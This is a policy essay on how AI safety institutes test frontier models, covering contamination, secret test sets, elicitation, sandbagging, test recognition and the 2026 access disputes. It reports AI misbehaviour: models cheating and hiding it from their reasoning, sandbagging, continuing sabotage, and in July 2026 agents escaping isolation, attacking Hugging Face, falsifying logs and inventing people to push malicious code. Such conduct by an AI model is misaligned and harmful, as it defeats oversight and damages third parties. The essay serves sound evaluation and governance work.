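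A model can still look up the answers during a test. *Benchmark Contamination* (2026) warns that a model with web access could find the answers to a benchmark on the day the benchmark is released. In CAISI's logs, NIST found models searching online for solutions to hacking challenges. These searches produced at least 0.3% of the logged results on Cybench, a public test. CAISI now runs coding tests offline. In cyber tests, it lets models install software but limits them to approved sites.

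Replacing items makes it harder to compare this year's models with last year's. CAISI's statistical method partly solves this. It assigns each model an ability θ and each item a difficulty δ, and puts the model's chance of success on the item at 1/(1 + e^−(θ−δ)). If the old and new tests share some items, or some models have taken both, the tester can place the results on one scale. But shared items stay in use longest, so they are the most likely to have leaked.

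Testers can attach a unique string of characters, often called a canary, to every test item to help trace leaks. Honest developers can search their training data for the string and remove any document that contains it. If a model reproduces the string, it was probably trained on documents that contain it. *AgentFairBench* (2026) looks first for an exact copy of its 28-character marker and then for near matches, in case the model has changed or dropped a character.

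*AgentFairBench* uses the same marker in its public files and on its private items, so the maintainers usually cannot tell from a match which of them leaked. Separate markers for the public part, the private part and each organisation that receives a copy would help identify the source. But someone may paraphrase an item and leave the marker out, or a developer may delete it, so a model that fails to reproduce the marker could still have been trained on the answers. The surest check is to search the training data, which developers of closed models do not let outsiders do.

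### Running a test on a developer's servers

However well a tester guards an item, the company can read it once the tester sends it to the company's model, because the prompt arrives on the company's servers as ordinary text. The company may promise not to log it, as AISI asks, but an engineer could still save it by mistake, and the tester would have no way to know.

Testers can keep their test items secret from the developer of an open-weight model by running the model on their own computers. Developers of closed models are reluctant to hand over a copy. Trask and colleagues know of no outside evaluator that has received one in order to keep a benchmark secret.

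One proposal is to run the test in a secure enclave, a protected environment that encrypts its memory so that even the computer's owner cannot read it. The chip signs a fingerprint of the software it is running. The developer and the tester both check this fingerprint, then the developer sends in the model and the tester sends in the test items, both over encrypted connections. The enclave runs the test, releases the results both sides have agreed to share, and shuts down.

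In 2024, OpenMined tried an early version with AISI and Anthropic, using the old GPT-2 model and five rows from a biology dataset. Trask and colleagues have since tested a commercial model, Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, on unused prompts from the safety benchmark AILuminate. They ran a second test with private prompts from Singapore's AI safety institute.

The trial showed that the process can work, but it still required considerable trust in Google. Google owned the model, supplied the cloud computers and signed the report confirming that the enclave was genuine. Some of its code could not be inspected. The set-up protects well against an accidental leak but much less well against a company determined to see the items. The trial also used a small model on a single graphics chip, whereas the largest models need many chips. Trask and colleagues found that legal agreements and code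 review now cause more delay than the computing does.

Until enclaves can handle frontier models, testers should assume that any item sent to a developer's server is partly exposed. They can record which company received each item and keep a reserve that no model has ever seen. If a model's score jumps unexpectedly, they can run some of the reserve to check whether the model has improved or memorized the answers. Items used this way are no longer unseen and must leave the reserve, so testers cannot do this for every release.

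### What secrecy costs

Outsiders found several problems with SWE-bench because they could see it. Its leaderboard published logs of each attempt, so when people noticed that models could find later fixes in a project's version history, they could check how much this had affected past scores. In *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating*, CAISI says it also learned from other testers' transcripts that it had been running the benchmark with internet access while they had not.

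An institute can catch some faults in its tests on its own. CAISI used AI to search its old transcripts and found that at least 4.8% of the logs for one internal cyber test contained a false success, in which the model had crashed a server instead of exploiting the intended flaw. But when a test is secret, the public depends on the institute to look for such faults and admit them.

Faulty items can also hide a model's dangerous capabilities. Suppose 16% of a secret test's items reject correct answers, the same share as in SWE-bench Verified. A model that could do every task would score 84%, so a rule requiring stronger safeguards at 90% would never apply to it.

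Secrecy is also unfair to a developer that wants to contest a result. The developer may learn that its model has exceeded a danger threshold without being able to check whether the answer key was wrong. Under a voluntary scheme, it can disagree and carry on, but if the law attached consequences to the score, it would have to accept a finding it could not examine. This is a strong objection to basing legal duties on secret items alone, but a weaker one if an independent person can examine the items on the developer's behalf.

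### Checking a secret test from outside

The best way to find faulty items is to have vetted reviewers check them. Reviewers can examine the questions, answers and transcripts under a duty of confidentiality, as approved experts do with trade secrets in court. But this is expensive. OpenAI's audit of 138 coding problems took at least 828 individual reviews, and biology items may require specialists with security clearances. Each extra reviewer also adds to the risk of a leak.

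Reviewing a sample takes less work, but an institute that chooses the sample could pick its best items. *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party* (Karamuk, Glinka and Wolff, 2026) describes a way to prevent this. The institute first computes a fingerprint of each item, a short code that changes if anyone alters the item, and registers the fingerprints with several independent servers. A few seconds later, a public source of random numbers that nobody controls determines which items the institute must reveal, and anyone can check that it revealed the right ones.

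If reviewers see a random 10% of a 1,000-item test, they have more than a 99% chance of seeing at least one of 50 bad items. The chance is about 65% with ten bad items and 10% with one. An institute could also cheat by registering the test repeatedly and showing only the most favorable sample. Five hidden attempts would raise its chance of concealing all ten bad items from 35% to 88%, so the servers must refuse repeated registrations under the same name. The institute could keep the sampled items usable by revealing them to vetted reviewers instead of the public.

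Published fingerprints are useful even without a sample. *MedPhysBench* has published one for its 1,200 private items and others for the wording and the marking software. Once the maintainers release the items, anyone can confirm that they did not change the test after seeing the results. The institute should add a secret random string to each item before computing its fingerprint, or someone could guess a short question and use the fingerprint to check the guess. A fingerprint proves that the test stayed the same, but not that the items were good or that the institute registered every item it used.

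A second institute could run the same items to catch mistakes in set-up. If CAISI and AISI got very different scores from one model, they would know to compare their tools and budgets. But both would repeat any error in the answer key, and more people would have access to the items. The second institute would often do better to write its own items to the same published specification. Agreement would then be much stronger evidence, though a disagreement could mean only that one set was harder. The two institutes came close to this in 2024, when each ran its own tests on the same unreleased Claude model.

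Delayed release lets outsiders check the test items. An institute could publish each set of items a fixed time after it stops using them, along with the answers and transcripts, and correct its old reports if readers find mistakes. It loses least by publishing items that every new model solves. As with reports on models, the delay needs a fixed limit, which should also cover how long a test can stay "in use". However, corrections may arrive long after a government has acted on the result.

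Hazardous biology items can never follow that route, so confidential review has to replace public scrutiny. The developer should be able to nominate some of the reviewers, subject to the same security checks. The reviewers should be free to publish how many items they examined and how many they found faulty, since neither number would help anyone build a weapon.

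## Deciding whether a low score can be trusted

A model that completes a task without cheating has shown that it can, but a failure may mean only that the tester used too weak a test to bring out the ability. A government that relies on a low score needs to know whether this is more likely than the model lacking the ability.

### Too few attempts

Suppose a model tries a task ten times and fails every time. If its true chance of success in each run is p and the runs are independent, the chance of ten failures is (1 − p)¹⁰. That equals 5% when p = 1 − 0.05^(1/10), or about 26%. So at 95% confidence, the model's true success rate could still be as high as about one in four. After 100 straight failures, the upper limit falls to about 3%.

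The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) ran each task ten times by default for its 2025 trends report. Ten runs per task can give a useful average over dozens of tasks, but ten failures on one task don't rule out that the model could sometimes complete it. Claude Opus 4.5 failed all five runs at the highest token limit on The Last Ones, AISI's simulated company network, a result compatible with a success rate of up to 45%.

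The more attempts an attacker can afford, the lower the limit needs to be. A model that succeeds 3% of the time has about a 95% chance of at least one success in 100 attempts. Those attempts would cost $16,800 at $168 a run, the median for GPT-6.2 Astra on the harder Zero Energy range. A tester would need 299 runs without a success to bring the limit down to 1%, and those runs would cost about $50,000. AISI has released a tool, optstop, that saves money by adding runs where results are uncertain and stopping where they are already precise.

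This arithmetic does not protect against a mistake that affects every run, such as a bad prompt.

### Poor elicitation

Elicitation is the prompting, tools, attempts and computing budget that a tester uses to get the best performance from a model. UK AISI has tried rewriting prompts, changing settings such as how much the model's answers vary, fine-tuning the model on similar tasks, getting past its safeguards and building better software around it.

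These efforts can change a score considerably. In one experiment, AISI researchers spent two weeks improving a hacking agent's instructions, tools and structure. This raised the agent's success rate by nearly 10 percentage points without any change to the model itself. The improved agent also needed only about 13% as many tokens to reach a success rate of 25%.

Larger computing budgets also raise scores outside cybersecurity. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* tested up to 12 models on seven benchmarks that also covered software engineering, mathematics and medicine. Success rates rose by up to 25% with more computing, according to The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents*.

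Giving every model the same prompt can put some at a disadvantage. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) found that a prompt could work well on one model and do little better than chance on another. To find out the most a model can do, a tester therefore has to adapt the prompt to that model.

AISI acknowledges that its 2025 results may be too low because it often could not fine-tune the models, did not use the largest possible computing budgets and did not always build special tools for each model. A score that is still rising after the latest round of such improvements is only a minimum estimate of the model's ability. If several different improvements add almost nothing, the score is more likely to be near the model's limit.

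### Refusals and faulty items

Suppose a model refuses 40 of 100 questions and correctly answers 30 of the other 60. Its score is 30%, but it was right on half of the questions it attempted. If it could have answered all 40 refused questions correctly, its true score would be 70%. The tester should therefore report refusals separately, or repeat the test on a version of the model that does not refuse.

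AISI's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* reviewed 6,390 transcripts and found both refusals and faults in the tools that models were using. Another AISI review found "soft refusals", which are easier to miss because the model avoids the task without plainly declining it. Refusals can also hide how a model would behave. Souly and colleagues found no confirmed sabotage of safety research in the four models they tested, but two of the models frequently refused to take part in the research.

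Broken items lower scores too, as they did on SWE-bench Verified. ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30–40% of the hacking benchmark's tasks cannot be solved in the intended way. To find such items, someone has to try to solve every item in the intended way, under the same conditions the model will face.

Some models respond to a hard or impossible task by cheating. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model tested sometimes tried to cheat, in some cases by attacking systems outside the test. The rate for GPT-5.4 was 14.1%, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. More capable models did not consistently cheat more often.

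Runs in which the model passes by cheating need their own category. Counting them as successes makes the score too high, but counting them as failures can make it too low, because the model may never have seriously tried to solve the task as intended.

### Sandbagging

A model could also do badly on purpose, or "sandbag". AISI has confirmed that models, including open-weight models several generations behind the frontier, can sandbag subtly when told to. It is less clear whether they do so without being told. AISI used an automated monitor to search more than 2,700 transcripts from its past tests and found no model reasoning about an intention to underperform. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), argues that evidence is growing that sandbagging already happens. Both could be right if models sandbag in scenarios that give them a reason to, but rarely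 in ordinary tests.

AISI's later work on cheating makes its search for sandbagging less reassuring. Models often cheated without mentioning it in their chain of thought, and when AISI asked them about it afterwards, they called the cheating wrong less than half the time. They might also sandbag without writing anything that a monitor would notice.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes an exercise that AISI, the research group FAR.AI and Anthropic ran to see whether testers could catch sandbagging. One team trained two of five models to underperform on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. The password let the team prove that the models still had the ability. A second team had 160 person-hours to identify the two sandbaggers by reading transcripts, trying different prompts and measuring the models' internal activity. It caught one,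 missed the other and wrongly flagged all three normal models, so it classified only one of the five correctly, fewer than would be expected from tossing a coin.

The second team then got another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models. Training on a single correct answer from the relevant test restored the sandbaggers' full performance, and the team found the sandbagger it had missed. But the same training also improved some of the normal models, so a higher score did not prove sandbagging. The team still classified only two of the five models correctly.

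This result is still encouraging for governments, because a tester judging danger needs to know what the model can do, but not necessarily why its first score was low. The tester can train the model on a few correct answers and use the higher score. However, this requires fine-tuning access, and the answers must come from the same kind of test, because training on other tasks did not work.

The remedy also might not work on a model that had started sandbagging on its own. Taylor and colleagues warn that underperformance may be easier to remove when a team has deliberately trained it into a model. They studied only ten models, including five from a practice round, and used tests with clear right answers.

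### When a model recognises the test

Li and colleagues, who include AISI researchers, measured how well 12 models could recognise a test. They took 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked each model which kind it was reading. They scored the models by AUROC, the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen test transcript as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing would score 0.5 and perfect recognition 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than that company's older ones.

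These models were answering a direct question. During a real test, a model might not consider whether it was in one, or might notice and carry on as usual. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites research by Knecht and colleagues, who found that saying they are being tested has little effect on reasoning models' behaviour. But in a few of the transcripts AISI searched for sandbagging, models noticed the test and acted differently. In another case, an outside evaluator declined to give an assessment of a model's alignment because the model seemed to recognise the evaluation.

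A model's ability to recognise that it is being tested is a bigger problem for tests of how it chooses to behave than for tests of what it can do. A model that recognises a cyber range still has to break into it, so success without cheating is good evidence of ability. But a model that behaves well in a simulated office may be doing so only because it has recognised the test. It could also behave worse than usual if it concludes that its actions there have no real consequences.

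AISI's *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research* describes a test of four Anthropic models in 297 simulated research scenarios. None started sabotaging the work on its own. But all four could reliably tell the scenarios from real use when asked, so AISI urged caution about the result.

AISI also started the models partway through tasks where the earlier work already showed an attempt at sabotage. Claude Mythos Preview continued the sabotage 7% of the time, Sonnet 4.6 4% of the time, Opus 4.6 3% of the time, and Opus 4.7 never. Three of the four models therefore looked safe in one set of scenarios but less safe in the other.

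Keeping test items secret stops models from memorising the answers during training, but it does little to stop them from recognising a test, because an unfamiliar item can still look like one. A model can also recognise a test from its setting. In April 2026, AISI reported that an agent running inside one of its isolated test environments had identified the institute by name and worked out who was operating it, despite AISI's initial countermeasures. Secrecy also doesn't prevent sandbagging or refusals, or make up for poor elicitation.

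Li and colleagues recommend publishing a measure of how recognisable each test is alongside its results. Testers with white-box access may also be able to stop recognition from changing a model's behaviour. Hua and colleagues trained a model to behave differently when it recognised a test, then adjusted its internal activity so that it behaved during tests as it did with real users.

### The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face

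In July 2026, several OpenAI models attacked real systems during a test of their hacking ability. OpenAI was running them on ExploitGym with reduced safeguards and had tried to isolate them from the internet, but they got around its controls. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that the models compromised parts of the company's own research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data.

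OpenAI let METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, investigate the attack. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents communicated through an unauthorised message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Around 95% of the attackers were copies of an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. Almost all the others were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol.

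METR looked at 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour and found that 97 had shown interest in the evaluation's scorer. Understanding or reaching it seemed to be the main motive for about 60%, while about 30% mainly wanted solutions or records of other agents' attempts. Many had concluded that their own task was impossible and wanted to pass anyway. They also expected the scorer to check how they had obtained their answers, but OpenAI had not set up such a check.

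The percentages are rough because METR used AI agents to classify the motives and did not have time to check their work carefully. OpenAI decided which dates the investigation would cover.

Scoring material needs protection from the model under test as well as from developers and the public. Answers, scoring software and the official record of each run should be on systems that the model cannot read or change. Testers rely on the record to find cheating and refusals. METR found falsified entries in about 7% of the transcripts it examined, though all the cases it found were small experiments.

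The attack also shows that testing can cause harm, and OpenAI was not the only tester to face this risk. On 28 July, AISI discovered that agents in one of its cyber tests had been targeting real people and organisations. AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 runs, 17 of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5. In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and invented several people to persuade the project's maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI has found no resulting harm.

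AISI had given the agents open internet access and switched off the developers' cyber filters. In some runs, a faulty prompt also made the task seem impossible within the rules. AISI now requires its staff to justify any internet access. It is adding monitoring that can block an agent during a run, and more checks that tasks can be solved as intended.

Some of these precautions may lower scores. For example, a model without internet access cannot download a tool that a real attacker would have. Testers can reduce the problem by installing common tools beforehand, but they should still report the restrictions.

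### What to check before accepting a reassuring result

A report that finds "no dangerous capability" should let the reader check:

- **Runs:** How many times did the model attempt each important task, and what success rate can the tester rule out? A report of no successes in ten runs should give the 26% limit.
- **Effort:** How long did the tester spend on elicitation for this particular model, and was the score still rising when the work stopped?
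- **Access:** Were the safeguards off, and could the tester fine-tune the model?
- **Failures:** How many came from refusals, broken tools or cheating? Did a person read a sample of the transcripts?
- **Items:** Has anyone solved each task by the intended route? It also helps to include a model already known to have the ability, because if that model fails too, the test is probably at fault.
- **Recognition:** How easily could the model tell that it was in a test, and did it behave differently when it noticed?
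- **Coverage:** Which abilities did the tester leave out? AISI has found that models' performance varies greatly between areas of hacking, so a low score in one says little about the others.

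## Checking whether companies keep voluntary commitments

Testers can make these checks only if a developer gives them access. Under a voluntary scheme, access depends on the developer keeping its promises, which are often weaker than people remember.

### How to judge a promise

A reviewer can start with the exact wording of the commitment, because speeches and press releases tend to make a promise sound stronger than it is. The next step is to decide what would count as breaking it, preferably before finding out what the company did. The reviewer can then look for evidence from someone other than the company.

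A voluntary commitment is easier to check when it is specific. If a developer promises only to "work with governments on testing", a single meeting might satisfy that, so it would be almost impossible to show a breach. Suppose it instead promises to give AISI every model that beats its previous best, with safeguards off, at least 20 business days before any customer gets it. The dates on which AISI and the first customer got a model would then be enough to show a breach, although the developer could still dispute whether that model beat its previous best.

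Outsiders often can't get those dates. A parliamentary question in January 2026 asked whether AISI had received early access to the latest models from OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta. Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, replied that the government "does not give a running commentary" on the models being tested. Commercial secrecy is no longer a good reason for refusing to comment once a model is on sale. The government says AISI's findings lead to "tangible changes" before release, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence*, but such a general statement doesn't show whether a particular company kept its promise.

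Evidence of a breach is also of limited use if nobody can act on it. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) uses a standard account of accountability with three conditions: outsiders can see what the company did, a competent body can make it explain itself, and that body can impose consequences. American regulation of medical devices meets all three, because the regulator reviews evidence before sale, holds public advisory meetings and can order recalls. Voluntary commitments on AI testing usually give no one a power comparable to ordering a recall.

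Parliament can at least ask for explanations, though it has had trouble getting them even from AISI. In *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, Byrne (2026) complained that AISI took almost two months to answer a request to meet the committee he chairs, then proposed a date when the committee's members were unavailable.

### What the companies promised

Seven companies made eight commitments to the White House in July 2023. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. The commitments include internal and external red-teaming for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and sharing information about risks with governments and other companies. But the external testers can be private contractors, and a company can share information with a government without giving it a model to test.

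The commitments also cover fewer models than their general language suggests. The July version applied to models more powerful than the current industry frontier, and the September version to models more powerful than the company's own best. Suppose the industry's best model scores 90 on some measure of ability, and a company whose best model scores 70 releases one that scores 80. Only the September version would cover the new model.

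At Bletchley Park in November 2023, governments and leading companies agreed that both had a role in testing the next generation of models, before and after release. Sunak called this a landmark agreement to work together on testing new models before release, but the written statement did not specify which models a company would hand over, in what version or how long before launch. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* gave the new body the job of "examining, evaluating, and testing new types of AI", but could not oblige a company to supply any.

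The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which 16 companies made at the Seoul summit in May 2024, are more detailed. Each company promised to assess its frontier models before deployment, to set thresholds beyond which the risks would be intolerable, and to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France in February 2025. Under the commitments, companies should consider the results of external evaluations "as appropriate", such as those by independent evaluators or their "home governments". For OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, that is the US government, so the wording gives AISI no special claim to test their models. Companies also promised to explain "how, if at all," governments and other outsiders take part in assessing risks, which a company could do by stating that they take no part.

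None of the three agreements therefore commits a company to giving a government a particular model by a particular date. A company can refuse AISI early access without violating the wording of any of them, even if a critic calls the refusal a broken pledge.

OpenAI and Anthropic made newer promises to a parliamentary committee in October 2026, according to *Deklaracja OpenAI i Anthropic w sprawie niebezpiecznych modeli AI*, a report by the Polish broadcaster TVN24. MPs asked what the companies would do if AISI or the British intelligence agencies warned that a model was dangerous. OpenAI's representative said the company would investigate at once and could halt the model's training or release. Anthropic's representative said it would withdraw a model if the evidence was convincing. Both added that they do not always control models that run on other companies' systems. These promises are clearer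 than the earlier ones about what would follow a warning, but the company still decides whether the evidence is convincing, and AISI can produce such evidence only if it has access to the model.

### Scoring the White House commitments

The most thorough check on any of these agreements is *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* by Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025). They broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company carries out external red-teaming or has a programme to detect insider threats. They then scored each of the 16 companies on every indicator, giving 480 scores in total. They used only what the companies themselves had publicly disclosed by the end of 2024, not leaks, press reports or outside analysis.

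The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83% (25 of the 30 indicators), and Apple scored lowest, at 13%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, took the top six places with at least 60% each. Companies that had signed earlier also tended to score higher.

Companies did worst on protecting model weights, the learned numbers someone would need to steal to copy a model. The average score was 17%, and 11 of the 16 companies, including Meta and Nvidia, scored zero. Given that average, the other five (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI) must have averaged about 54%, so even they documented only about half of what the commitment required.

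A zero means that the researchers did not find enough public evidence that the company had kept its promise, not that the company had broken it. This distinction matters most for security, because a company may have good reasons not to describe how it guards its weights. Some signatories also do little model development, so the commitment hardly applies to them. The 17% is therefore better evidence that the public cannot check this promise than that companies neglect security.

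The scoring could also be too generous, because a company gets credit for documents describing what it does and nobody checks whether they are accurate. Large companies with staff to write such documents have an advantage, which may explain part of the Frontier Model Forum's lead. The scores also cannot show whether a company would have done the same things without the commitments.

The study is also a limited measure of government testing, because only one of its 30 indicators specifically concerns sharing information with government and none requires a company to let a government test a model. A company could score 100% without ever having allowed such a test. This limit comes from the commitments themselves, since the researchers took each indicator directly from the text.

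Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments specify what evidence would show that a company had met them, and that companies report on each commitment, for example after six months. For early access, a company could report one line per model, giving the version, the date the institute received it and the release date. The institute could confirm these details without revealing any test results.

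### Late and missing tests

The first public dispute was over the Bletchley agreement. In April 2024, Politico reported that OpenAI and Meta had not given AISI access to their upcoming models, and that Anthropic had released its Claude 3 models in March without AISI testing them first. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told Politico that pre-deployment testing was a nice idea but very difficult to implement. The report showed that AISI had much less access than Sunak had described, but not that any company had clearly breached the agreement, which set no deadline. AISI was then less than six months old, and it tested an Anthropic model before release later that year.

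A promise with a date is easier to check, because anyone can see whether a company missed the deadline without knowing anything about its models. The Seoul commitments required companies to publish safety frameworks by February 2025, but Elon Musk's company xAI published only a draft that month. In the draft, xAI said it would release a final version within three months, but it did not do so until August.

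The dispute over Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was harder to settle. Google made the model available on 25 March 2025 without a safety report. It published a short model card 22 days later and fuller test results on 28 April. Google mentioned outside testers in the fuller document but did not name them. In an August letter organised by the campaign group PauseAI, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking its Seoul commitments.

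Google said in the spring that the first version was an experimental release, that it had already run safety tests, and that it would publish a model card when the model was more widely available. In August, it told Time magazine that it was keeping its public commitments, including those from Seoul, and that AISI and other outside groups had tested the model. It also confirmed that AISI had received the model only after the March release.

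The critics had a reasonable case on transparency, because people were using the model for weeks before they could read Google's assessment of its dangers. Calling a release experimental does not make it less risky for its users. However, the dispute reflects the wording of the Seoul text at least as much as Google's conduct. The text sets no deadline for publishing results and does not require AISI to test a model before launch, so Google could argue that it had complied.

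Google has since disclosed more. Google DeepMind (2025) named Apollo Research, Vaultis and Dreadnode among the outside experts who had tested Gemini 3, and the parliamentary question that Narayan declined to answer presupposed that AISI had tested that model before release. Google published a 217-page safety report for Gemini 4 Argon in autumn 2026. The blogger thezvi, in *Gemini 4 Argon*, praised the report's length but often could not tell what the scores meant, and thought Google had chosen comparisons that made the model look good. Public criticism may be one reason Google disclosed more, but its models had also become more capable, which gave it other reasons to test them more carefully.

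### Why a developer might skip a test

Even a developer that values testing may worry that a rival will launch first while it waits for results. A simple example with two developers shows how this worry can undermine a voluntary scheme. Each developer either lets a government test its next model or skips the test. The table gives one developer's benefit from each combination of choices, in arbitrary units.

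| | Rival tests | Rival skips |
|---|---|---|
| Developer tests | 8 | 4 |
| Developer skips | 10 | 5 |

If the rival tests, the developer gets 10 by skipping and 8 by testing. If the rival skips, the developer gets 5 by skipping and 4 by testing. The developer therefore does better by skipping, whatever the rival does. The rival faces the same choice, so both skip and get 5 each, even though each would have got 8 if both had tested. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

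Now suppose skipping carries a penalty of 3. A developer that skips alone gets 7, which is less than the 8 it would get by testing. If both skip, each gets 2, but either could get 4 by testing instead. Testing is now the better choice in both cases. Any penalty above 2 would have this effect if it were certain. If a developer has only a 50% chance of being caught, the penalty has to be above 4, which is one reason independent records of access matter.

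The model leaves out several reasons why companies submit AI systems voluntarily. Government testers give them free expertise, which helped repair ChatGPT Agent and Anthropic's filters. OpenAI credited this work with increasing the adoption of AI as well as improving security. In the model, a benefit of 3 that companies can get only from testing affects their choice as much as a penalty of 3 for skipping it.

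Reputation matters too. OpenAI told MPs it had scrapped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model "didn't refuse enough", according to LBC's *OpenAI ‘not racing to the bottom’ on AI safety, MPs told*. This is the company's own account, and it concerns whether to release a model, not whether to let a government test one. But it suggests a developer will sometimes give up an early launch, perhaps because an unsafe product could hurt it more than a delay would.

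Governments could also buy AI only from developers that submit their models for testing, which would reward submission without making it a general legal duty. This would give governments less influence over developers that earn little from public contracts. Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest a related role for AISI, helping to set the standards that firms must meet to evaluate models for critical national infrastructure.

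The two developers also face this choice again at every release. Suppose each tests as long as the other does, but stops for good if the other skips. A company that skips then gains 2 once and loses 3 at every later release, when both get 5 instead of 8. If each release matters a fraction *d* as much to the company as the one before, the future losses add up to 3*d*/(1 − *d*). These losses outweigh the gain when *d* is above 0.4, so testing can last without any penalty if companies care enough about future releases. But this works only if each company can see whether the other has tested, so a government that keeps this secret weakens one of the main incentives to comply with its own voluntary scheme. Later losses would also matter little to a company that expects one release to put it permanently ahead.

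### How AISI lost and regained early access in 2026

Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records that a British minister told the House of Lords in June 2026 that AISI was one of a handful of organisations with access to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable before their release. Officials were already worried about losing such access. In August, the Cabinet Office ordered an urgent assessment of that risk, according to *Anthropic отказала Британии в доступе к новой ИИ-модели* by the Azerbaijani news site Minval Politika, which retells Financial Times reporting.

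Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without giving it to AISI. ITPro reported that this was the first time Anthropic had excluded the institute from its pre-release testing, although similar American organisations had received the model. Ticong (2026), in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, points out that AISI missed the period before launch when a developer can still change the safeguards. Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions in about 30% of runs in one simulation, down from about 80% for Mythos 5. AISI had exposed Mythos 5's misbehaviour weeks earlier, but it could not check the claimed improvement before release.

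AISI could still examine Fable 5.1, which Anthropic made generally available. It uses the same underlying model as Mythos 5.1 but blocks some of the work that Mythos 5.1 will do for vetted users, so it is a poor substitute in a capability test.

That same month, by contrast, OpenAI let AISI test GPT-6 Astra before its public release. De Zoete cited this in his September letter to MPs about the loss of Mythos 5.1, writing that AISI's "trusted relationships" let it test models that represented jumps in ability across the industry. *ΗΠΑ*, on the Greek news site enikos.gr, quotes him as adding that AISI still had early access to some of the most capable models. This was accurate, but AISI could no longer count on seeing every important model.

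On 24 September, after de Zoete wrote his letter, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from AISI until American testing was complete. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models* reports that the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. Officials wanted to secure American systems before sharing the models with partners. A British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard, though the British government played down its likely effect. That week, Prime Minister Andy Burnham was at the United Nations promoting a leading role for AISI.

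The request concerned who should test first and did not rule out British testing altogether. But if American testing lasted until shortly before launch, AISI would have too little time to test, or none. A senior American official said that having American testers go first had been "our policy with every new frontier model that comes out". That is hard to reconcile with AISI's early access to Mythos, Fable and GPT-6 Astra, unless American testers had finished with each of them first.

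The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the White House had reversed the request. According to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), American developers could again share models with AISI before release without going against the administration. Cavanaugh and Camilleri count 17 days from the newspaper report of the request to the report of its reversal. Counting from the launch of Mythos 5.1, the disruption lasted 40 days. Nobody has published when the White House made and withdrew its request, so neither figure measures exactly how long it was in force.

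On 12 October, Narayan announced that AISI was testing the latest models, including Gemini 4 Argon. The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us* quotes him as saying that ministers had worked for weeks to "retain access", including at a gathering of AI developers hosted by the King in Scotland. The Indian Express noted that ministers had never confirmed a wider loss of access.

Argon was weak evidence that the problem was over, because the reported request had named OpenAI and Anthropic, and Argon is a Google model. Google had also put it through the American government's voluntary process, according to Hindustan Times' *Google Gemini 4 Argon is Alphabet’s most advanced model yet*. AISI's test of GPT-6.2 Astra in November, before its release, is better evidence that access to OpenAI's models had continued, but it does not show whether AISI ever received Mythos 5.1.

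### Commercial and political causes

The cause was political. The White House cited security in its request, which concerned a foreign testing body. Whatever OpenAI and Anthropic thought of British testing, they had to either withhold their models from AISI or risk the administration's displeasure.

The reason for withholding Mythos 5.1 is less certain. Minval Politika reports that some British officials suspected Anthropic had acted at the administration's request, but they had no confirmation. Anthropic said at the launch that it was working with the US government to extend access to partners at home and abroad, which fits that suspicion. The company had taken its most advanced models off the global market for several weeks that summer because of American export controls, so it had reason to be cautious even without a new request.

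But a restriction to American organisations does not fully explain the decision. Ticong notes that AISI had tested Mythos 5 despite a similar restriction. Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public and might have wanted to avoid another critical report, but no public evidence shows that this influenced its decision. A wish to launch sooner is an even weaker explanation, because American organisations already had the model and AISI might have tested it at the same time without much delay. The political explanation seems more likely, though Anthropic has not confirmed it.

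Commercial pressure is a better explanation for the Gemini 2.5 Pro case. Google released the model in a crowded market before AISI had received it, and no government is known to have asked Google to wait. The evidence is still circumstantial, because Google has never said that competition was the reason.

A remedy for one cause may not work on the other. A penalty or a common deadline can stop a careful developer from losing ground to a rival that skips, but neither removes pressure from another government. In the two-developer example, suppose Britain imposes the penalty of 3 for skipping, but White House pressure lowers a developer's payoff from testing with AISI by 3. If its rival tests, a developer now gets 5 by testing and 7 by skipping. If its rival skips, it gets 1 by testing and 2 by skipping. Skipping is again the better choice in both cases, and Britain would have to raise its penalty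 above 5 to make testing the better choice in both.

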